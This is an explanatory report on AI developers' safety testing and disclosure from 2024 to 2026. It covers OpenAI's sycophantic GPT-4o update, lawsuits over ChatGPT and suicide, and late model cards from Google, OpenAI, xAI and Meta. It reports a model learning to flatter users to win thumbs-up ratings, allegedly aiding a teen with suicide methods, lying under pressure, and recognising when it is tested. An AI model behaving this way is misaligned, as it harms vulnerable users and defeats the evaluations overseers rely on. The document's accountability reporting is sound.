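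Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the decline in testing. OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's six months improving the model's behavior, and automated tests do run faster. Still, the company defended the shorter schedule instead of denying it, and that schedule is hard to reconcile with what Held had promised after GPT-4o.

### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI had a failure that more testing time might not have prevented. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and acknowledged that this could put users' mental health at risk. About 500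 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI makes an update of this kind by training an existing model further. It first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. The model then writes its own answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI rates them using several "reward signals", which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight each one has.

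The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the model could get higher ratings by being agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

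The updated model generally did well when OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, how often people press the thumbs-up button. They therefore shared a weakness with the training, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass them.

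The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, came closest to catching the problem. Some were uneasy about the change in tone, and some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy.

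The update had scored well and the users who tried it had liked it, but OpenAI also had a few subjective warnings about it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

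Some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed the fault before release, but the company gave their warning less weight than the product's popularity and released the update anyway. This fits Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" better than the complaint that testing was squeezed into a week. Supporters of iterative deployment could still cite the episode in their favor, because OpenAI found the fault in real use and removed it within days.

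### What OpenAI promised afterward

OpenAI first explained itself on 29 April, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to the passage quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, dismissed the explanation as "paper thin". Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, recalled having made a similar criticism and was delighted with the much more detailed account that OpenAI published three days after the first. The critics may have influenced how much OpenAI disclosed, but the second account may also have been longer because the company had had more time to investigate.

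In the longer account, OpenAI made several promises:

- It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination (making things up) and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to the impressions of hands-on testers.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before release, in an "alpha" phase.
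- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has kept the promise about sycophancy tests at least in part. The system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes results on sycophancy. Later that month the company made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal. It had released a similarly small update in April with little notice, but it announced this one and said that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

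The promise to block launches is harder to check because outsiders rarely hear about a launch that didn't happen. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that a model's behavior can stop a release, but it is weak evidence that the company would hold back a popular model for being too agreeable. The promise of an alpha phase would be hard to break because OpenAI made it only for "some cases".

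On 14 May 2025, less than two weeks after the longer account, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' scores on some of its safety tests. At first the page covered harmful content, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucination, and whether a model prioritizes the right instructions when they conflict. OpenAI meant to keep updating the page, unlike a system card, and this is useful for a product that changes as often as ChatGPT. But the original categories did not include sycophancy, and the company chose both the tests and the results it published. The page increased disclosure, but how much it revealed about safety depended on whether the tests resembled real use.

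### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that GPT-4o gave their son information about suicide methods while encouraging him to keep talking. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

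The Raines' complaint makes more serious allegations about the launch timetable than the Post had reported, but adds little new evidence. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch up to the day before a Google event, that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The Post had reported the single week of testing and the employees' complaints, but had not reported that the launch was moved up, that months of testing had been planned, or that Altman overruled staff. The complaint cites only "reports" for the compressed testing. It also quotes William Saunders on "rushed" safety work, but he resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he did not witness the GPT-4o tests.

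Even if the whole timetable is accurate, it may have had little to do with Adam's death. The rushed tests the Post described covered catastrophic risks, and a second week of testing would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager. The Raines link the timetable to his death through the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They argue that the hurry left those rules contradictory, because the model had to refuse requests about self-harm but also assume good intentions and avoid asking users what they meant.

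In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers put more emphasis on intent. They allege that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced flat refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation. They say it loosened the rules again in February 2025 by removing self-harm from its list of disallowed content, and that it did this to keep people engaged. The published rules show what changed and when, but not why. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

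The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, which came out two weeks after Adam died and so cannot explain his death. OpenAI also said it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, which is more useful to the Raines because it suggests that the company knew of the risk earlier.

The Raines' best evidence about testing comes from the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions that used single prompts. It scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. The Raines infer that the company had originally tested the model almost entirely with isolated questions. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, which could explain part of the drop. But the figures are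 OpenAI's own, and it published them after people had been using GPT-4o for almost 15 months. They suggest that the choice of tests mattered more than how many days OpenAI spent testing.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit with plans to add parental controls and was exploring ways to connect users in crisis with real help, possibly through a network of licensed professionals. It has since introduced the parental controls, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had presumably started planning them before the Raines sued, but the lawsuit gave it a strong reason to finish.

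In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had evaded its safeguards and violated its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

A verdict might not settle whether OpenAI rushed the launch, because two of the Raines' claims rest on strict product liability. Under California law, a jury can find a product defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, however carefully the manufacturer tested it. The length of the tests matters more to their negligence claims, which concern whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

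### More families, and then the states

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in early November 2025, again alleging that it had released GPT-4o without adequate safety testing. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies to demand more rigorous testing and protection against "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

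In later lawsuits, the lawyers repeated the story of the launch with fewer qualifications. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, states as fact that months of testing were reduced to one week, where the Raines had written "according to reports". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains nearly the same passage. Both repeat the anonymous employee's remark about the launch party, which comes from the Post. Much of the one-week claim goes back to that one article, so its appearance in several lawsuits does not mean that several witnesses support it. OpenAI's admission that the testing took a week is better evidence than any of the complaints.

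The private cases have moved slowly. In an order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve suits, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve pending that judge's assignment and barred new motions over discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery is probably the part of the litigation most likely to show what happened in spring 2024.

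OpenAI also has a legal defense that would avoid much of the argument about testing. Product liability law traditionally applies only to products, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. In a case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. It is unclear whether the California courts will do the same for ChatGPT.

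In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a federal lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the case duplicated a state lawsuit by his mother's estate, but Seeborg found the claims different enough to let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether GPT-4o was dangerous or badly tested.

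State governments then began to sue as well. Florida's Attorney General filed the first complaint in June 2026, naming Altman personally as a defendant. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, as Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports.

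That last claim gives the old complaint about rushed testing a new legal use. The Raines must connect OpenAI's conduct to one death, but the states are suing partly under consumer protection laws, so they can argue that OpenAI's statements about its testing were deceptive. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT treats young people, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Arkansas also wants to restrict OpenAI's testing of advanced models and its development of models that can improve themselves, though this request has little to do with GPT-4o.

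In reply, OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) lists some of them, including break reminders and limits on self-harm content for teenagers. The company added that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. Those figures may well be right, but they do not address the lawsuits, which concern the small number of people who use it very differently. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

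OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, so everything the states describe may have happened before then. The states respond that it is far from clear that the current version is any safer. The week before they sued, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

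The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the eight suits were still pending in mid-November, when California filed a separate one over the hack. More families have joined the litigation in San Francisco, where Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in October, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

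## Missing and late safety reports

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o twelve weeks after people started using the model. Similar gaps led to public disputes over three more launches in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish one. xAI released Grok 4 in July without telling reporters whether a card existed. Google and xAI each published a card within six weeks, but the cards left out much of what critics wanted to know.

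### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo (2025), a vendor of AI security tests. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about its safety tests. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break three sets of promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a safety report for each significant new model. Later that year, it accepted a G7 code of conduct under which companies publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations. In Seoul in 2024, it promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, help assess its models' risks.

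Neither the White House text nor the passage of the G7 code that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline, but the Seoul promise was harder to evade. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It labeled the launch version "Experimental", later called the model a "preview", and tied its detailed report to the final release. People could already use the model, with some limits, through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, and Google said it was making it widely available to American college students, even though the labels suggest a product that was not quite public yet.

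Critics disagreed about what the missing card meant. Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that without one, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute went further and told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Her comparison fits only if Google had put off the tests, and it may have put off only the report. Transformer's narrower point is stronger, because Google's assurance was of little use to anyone who did not already trust the company.

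Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) described the card as six pages long. The page numbers in the copy cited here run to seven, but the last page has only a short list of safeguards. A table comparing the model's performance with that of its competitors fills a whole page.

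The safety results take up much less space. Google gave five figures from automated tests, each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. For example, text answers broke its safety policies less often, by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the older model's rate, so a reader can't tell whether violations were common or rare. It listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers the most severe risks, but gave no results from them and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". It named no outside testers. The main safety limitations it admitted were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

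Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager". Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, also reported complaints about missing safety details. Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the launch and still had not finished. He said it was also possible that Google had the results but would not release them until the model reached all its users. This second explanation fits the model card slightly better, because Google wrote in the card that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google could have settled the question by giving the dates of its tests, but a spokesperson said only that any suggestion the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

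Google released a longer report in late June, about three months after launch. That did not end the dispute. On 29 August, Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, which the activist group PauseAI had published. The signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to do the following:

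- define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible;
- commit to a fixed timetable for publishing safety evaluations of every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, with the exact testing timelines.

The definition of deployment would have been the most useful change, because it would have stopped companies from delaying a report by calling a public model experimental. Google adopted none of the three requests, replying that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments. But it did say that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to say in April.

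Critics probably had some effect on the first card as well. Google promised a "forthcoming" report only after journalists had asked about it, and released the card a week after their article. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, also gives dates of 10 and 15 April 2025 for the cards of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google may have been catching up on its documentation while under scrutiny, although the list shows when each card was last updated, so those cards could have existed earlier.

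### GPT-4.1 and the "frontier" exemption

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card came out. The company told reporters that GPT-4.1 would not get its own card because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The dispute was therefore about whether the model needed a card rather than how late the card was.

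Kahn and Nolan explain the reasoning behind the exemption. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's best model, since its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models that Wednesday with a system card, in which it reported that neither reached the High threshold in any of the three categories it tracked: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the stronger models were below the threshold, GPT-4.1 probably was too.

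This is a reasonable argument, but the card that would have supported it was not yet public when OpenAI made its statement. A model that scores lower on many benchmarks may still be better at something dangerous. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limit. Without a report, they wrote, nobody could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

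The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the July 2023 White House commitments, which OpenAI signed. They compare a new model with those on the market at that time, not with the company's current best, so GPT-4.1 was arguably covered. Writing about the British letter in August, Nolan listed GPT-4.1 among the cases in which companies seemed to retreat from such pledges after signing them.

A model can also cause trouble without being the most capable one. The GPT-4o update released eleven days after GPT-4.1 flattered users, a problem unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks. People would still have learned something about GPT-4.1 from a system card that covered only its ordinary behavior.

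OpenAI later found a way to document smaller releases that took less work. For GPT-5.1, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with updated results on its basic safety tests, which by then included mental health and emotional reliance. A similar addendum would have answered much of the complaint about GPT-4.1.

### Grok 4 and the criticism from rival laboratories

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the date given in Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalog page for customers of its cloud service. The next day Willison, an independent software developer, remarked on his blog that the model had no card. An earlier version of Grok had just caused an uproar by praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

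Safety researchers at two rival companies then criticized xAI in public. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and wondered what tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*.

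Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had never joined the White House commitments but had signed the ones in Seoul. The company did not answer her questions about whether it had a model card or would publish one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

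OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok, so the criticism should be treated with some caution. But anyone could check the central claim by looking for a card, and Willison had looked and found none. Marks also complained that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI acknowledged behavior of this kind when it announced a fix. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had tested and offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and on resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. Microsoft was offering Grok 4 to its own customers, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

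The two researchers were less accurate about the rest of the industry. Marks said that xAI had broken with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Futurism reported that Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as labs that customarily publish cards. Yet Google had been three weeks late that spring, and Barak's employer had refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1. xAI was still the worst of the three because it had not published safety tests for earlier Grok models either.

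### What xAI eventually published

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August, 42 days after launch. xAI could have posted an earlier version, but there was none when Nolan wrote on 17 July, so the real delay was between 8 and 42 days. The card is eight pages long, and the last page contains only references. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the company's first model card.

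xAI's card for Grok 4 was in some ways more informative than Google's first card, since it gave absolute scores and covered dangerous capabilities. xAI called the model's knowledge of biology its area of highest concern. On a test of virology laboratory problems, human experts score 22.1%, while Grok 4 scored 60% in the version for software developers and 71% in the consumer version. xAI cautioned that such scores measure knowledge that people could misuse and do not necessarily mean a higher risk. It also said it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Before the card appeared, the public did not know the scores or whether any such filters existed.

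According to the card, Grok 4 also contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time when xAI gave it questions designed to pressure it into lying.

xAI did not test for help with radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials. For its claim that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, it relied partly on a third-party evaluator that it did not name.

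More importantly, xAI did not say when it ran the tests. It reported results for the versions "now available" to customers, and it had changed the model's standing instructions after the launch. According to the card, these instructions greatly reduced harmful answers. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's main test, but the version tested may have been safer than the one released on 9 July. The card is consistent with Hendrycks's claim that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't confirm that xAI did any of this testing before the launch.

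xAI made this clearer in its next card, six days later. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had tested the model before release. It had used the final version for the tests of misuse and behavior, and a nearly final version for those of dangerous capabilities.

xAI has continued to publish model cards. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cybersecurity and manipulation. xAI has also published cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

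Public embarrassment is a plausible reason for the first card, which followed within weeks of the complaints. European law may also have played a part, since xAI mentioned in the card that the versions it covered were available in the European Union.

### Short and long cards in 2026

By 2026 all the main American developers were publishing model cards for at least some of their leading models, and the arguments shifted to what the cards contained. In July, users on X compared them by page count, and one post claimed that Gemini 3.5 had no card. Gemini 3.5 Flash did have one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) dates from May and has seven pages, including the cover. The post may have meant the larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which, according to The Decoder, Google had not yet released.

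Much of that short card is references to other cards. Google sends readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations and safety policies of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it built on the older model. It relies largely on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for the most severe risks, and that model did not reach any of the danger levels in Google's framework. Google judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas, but ran extra cybersecurity tests because earlier models in the series had reached a warning threshold.

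Google had used the same method before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on results for Gemini 3 Pro, which were published separately in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Critics had complained in April 2025 that this kind of report was missing. The page count of one card therefore understates how much Google discloses about the series.

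This is close to OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1, but Google put it in writing and pointed to results that readers could look up. The argument is weaker for a model that is better than its predecessor at some things. Google wrote that 3.5 Flash excels at coding and at carrying out tasks on its own. Both abilities could matter for cyberattacks, so the extra tests were sensible.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has more than 20 pages, about three times as many as Google's. It has sections on cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards, but also on search and factual accuracy. In another version of the card, xAI described its primary purpose as showing where the model is most useful. A longer card can be more of a product description.

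Meta's reports are now far longer than Google's. In 2025 researchers criticized the card for Meta's Llama 4 model for being about as brief as Google's. When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, it announced a new kind of document in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and promised to share what it had found and where its evaluations fell short. In *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, Williams (2026) wrote on 20 April that the first report was 158 pages long and that Meta had released it "last week", which would mean it came out roughly five to eleven days after the model. A later version is dated 28 April.

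The delay mattered because Meta had summarized the results at launch. In its announcement it claimed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is less flattering:

- Before Meta added safeguards, it judged that the model probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons.
- In a test of harmful tasks that take several steps, Muse Spark complied 26% of the time, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
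- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized that it was being tested more often than any model it had examined before.

The last finding could undermine the report's other results, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Meta looked for this effect and found evidence of it in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or its decision to launch. On the multi-step tasks, Meta said that most of the attacks it had simulated were not possible in the released product. Unlike Google's first card, the report gives readers figures they can use to challenge these answers.

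Meta then published a safety report on time. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has the same date. The report runs to more than 110 pages, though some of them have little to do with danger. About ten cover general performance, and several more describe interviews with the model about its training and deployment.

Google and OpenAI also have better reporting habits now than in spring 2025. Google's list has cards for every numbered Gemini text model it has released from 3 Pro onward, up to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. But the list doesn't establish that each card was ready at launch. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it gives 27 June 2025, the date of an update ten weeks after the first card. OpenAI still publishes cards, although some of its 2026 cards have drawn complaints about missing risk tiers.

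Public criticism only partly explains these improvements. California's SB 53 has required some safety disclosure since January 2026, and Meta had hired an expensive new AI team that wanted to be taken seriously. Still, Google, xAI and Meta all published more detailed safety results after people criticized them for publishing little or nothing, and Google and xAI began improving before the law took effect.

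### The Chinese developers

Published safety results are much rarer in China. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 specific models, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had a result available at or before launch.

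A result counted only if it came from a test of a named model, for instance for harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A company's general claim that it had trained or tested its model for safety did not count. The standard was fairly easy to meet, since Google's thin model card of April 2025 would have met it. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Another 13 releases fall in neither group, presumably because the companies disclosed something that did not meet the definition.

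A company may have tested a model without publishing the results. Hendrycks said that xAI had tested Grok 4 before the public could see any results, and Google said the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chinese companies may also have tested privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. They have less legal reason to publish. According to the review, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess a frontier model's risks or publish the results. Z.AI is a partial exception because it made promises by signing the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

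The 3.6% figure also isn't enough to conclude that Chinese developers are worse than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. The best-known American system cards aren't enough to calculate one. They describe major launches, whereas the review covered 857 releases going back to 2021, two years before the White House commitments. A fair comparison would apply the same definition to everything American companies released over the same period, including models such as GPT-4.1. The American percentage might still be much higher.

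Another of the review's findings mostly avoids this problem. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. Meta published results in all three areas for Muse Spark, so the gap is real for at least some of the most capable models, whatever the percentages would be for the rest.

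## Public scorecards of AI developers

A single system card is a poor basis for comparing companies, so several outside groups have scored AI developers against a common list of questions, partly in the hope that a public ranking will push low-scoring companies to improve. The scores are good evidence of what companies publish but much weaker evidence of how safely those companies work.

### How the transparency index works

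The best-known scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a general AI model that can serve as the basis for many products, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies and one flagship model from each.

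The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterward, such as who uses the model and how the company reports incidents.

One indicator, "data size", gives a company a point for disclosing how much data it used to build its model. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed that its corpus contained 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model and got no point. Five of the 13 companies earned the point: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Only disclosure of the size counts, so a company could earn the point even if its corpus contained many pirated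 books.

In spring 2025, the researchers asked each of 23 companies to write a report covering every indicator. Seven agreed. The researchers used public documents to compile reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent helped them look for information they had missed. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

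Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond, though many went on to email and meet with the researchers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by almost 10 points. This makes the index fairer, but it also means a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts in. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Those that did could reveal things no outsider would have found, and secretive companies may be less likely to take part.

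### What the fall in 2025 means

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Three companies' scores fell sharply from 2024: the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31, and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

The averages are hard to compare because the researchers changed the test. They had used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, but for 2025 they kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the adapted indicators are stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for, because the researchers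 saw little use in learning that a language model can do "text generation".

Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Of the four newcomers, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025. Based on the published changes, that is only five or six points below their 2024 average. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost points.

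Some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. This is better evidence of growing secrecy, because changes to the scoring can't explain it. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. Meta once said it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its newer model it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use without the number of chips. It had also listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2, but published nothing similar for Llama 4. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.

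The index seems to have had no 2026 edition by mid-October of that year, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as being in its third edition. The latest scores are therefore somewhat out of date. xAI's score of 14 is for Grok 3, which came before the company's first model card, and Meta's 31 is for Llama 4, which came before the long safety report on Muse Spark.

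### Training data and risk tests

Companies disclose least about their training data. Five indicators cover its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it. The average score on these was 15%. Eight companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Companies did somewhat better on the 12 indicators about how they acquire data, averaging 31%. Google and Meta scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. IBM was the only company to name its main sources of licensed data, even though the press has reported many licensing deals between AI developers and publishers.

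Wan and colleagues attribute some of this secrecy to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky for a company to describe what it trained its models on. Google told them another reason was that details about training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, saying the information was proprietary.

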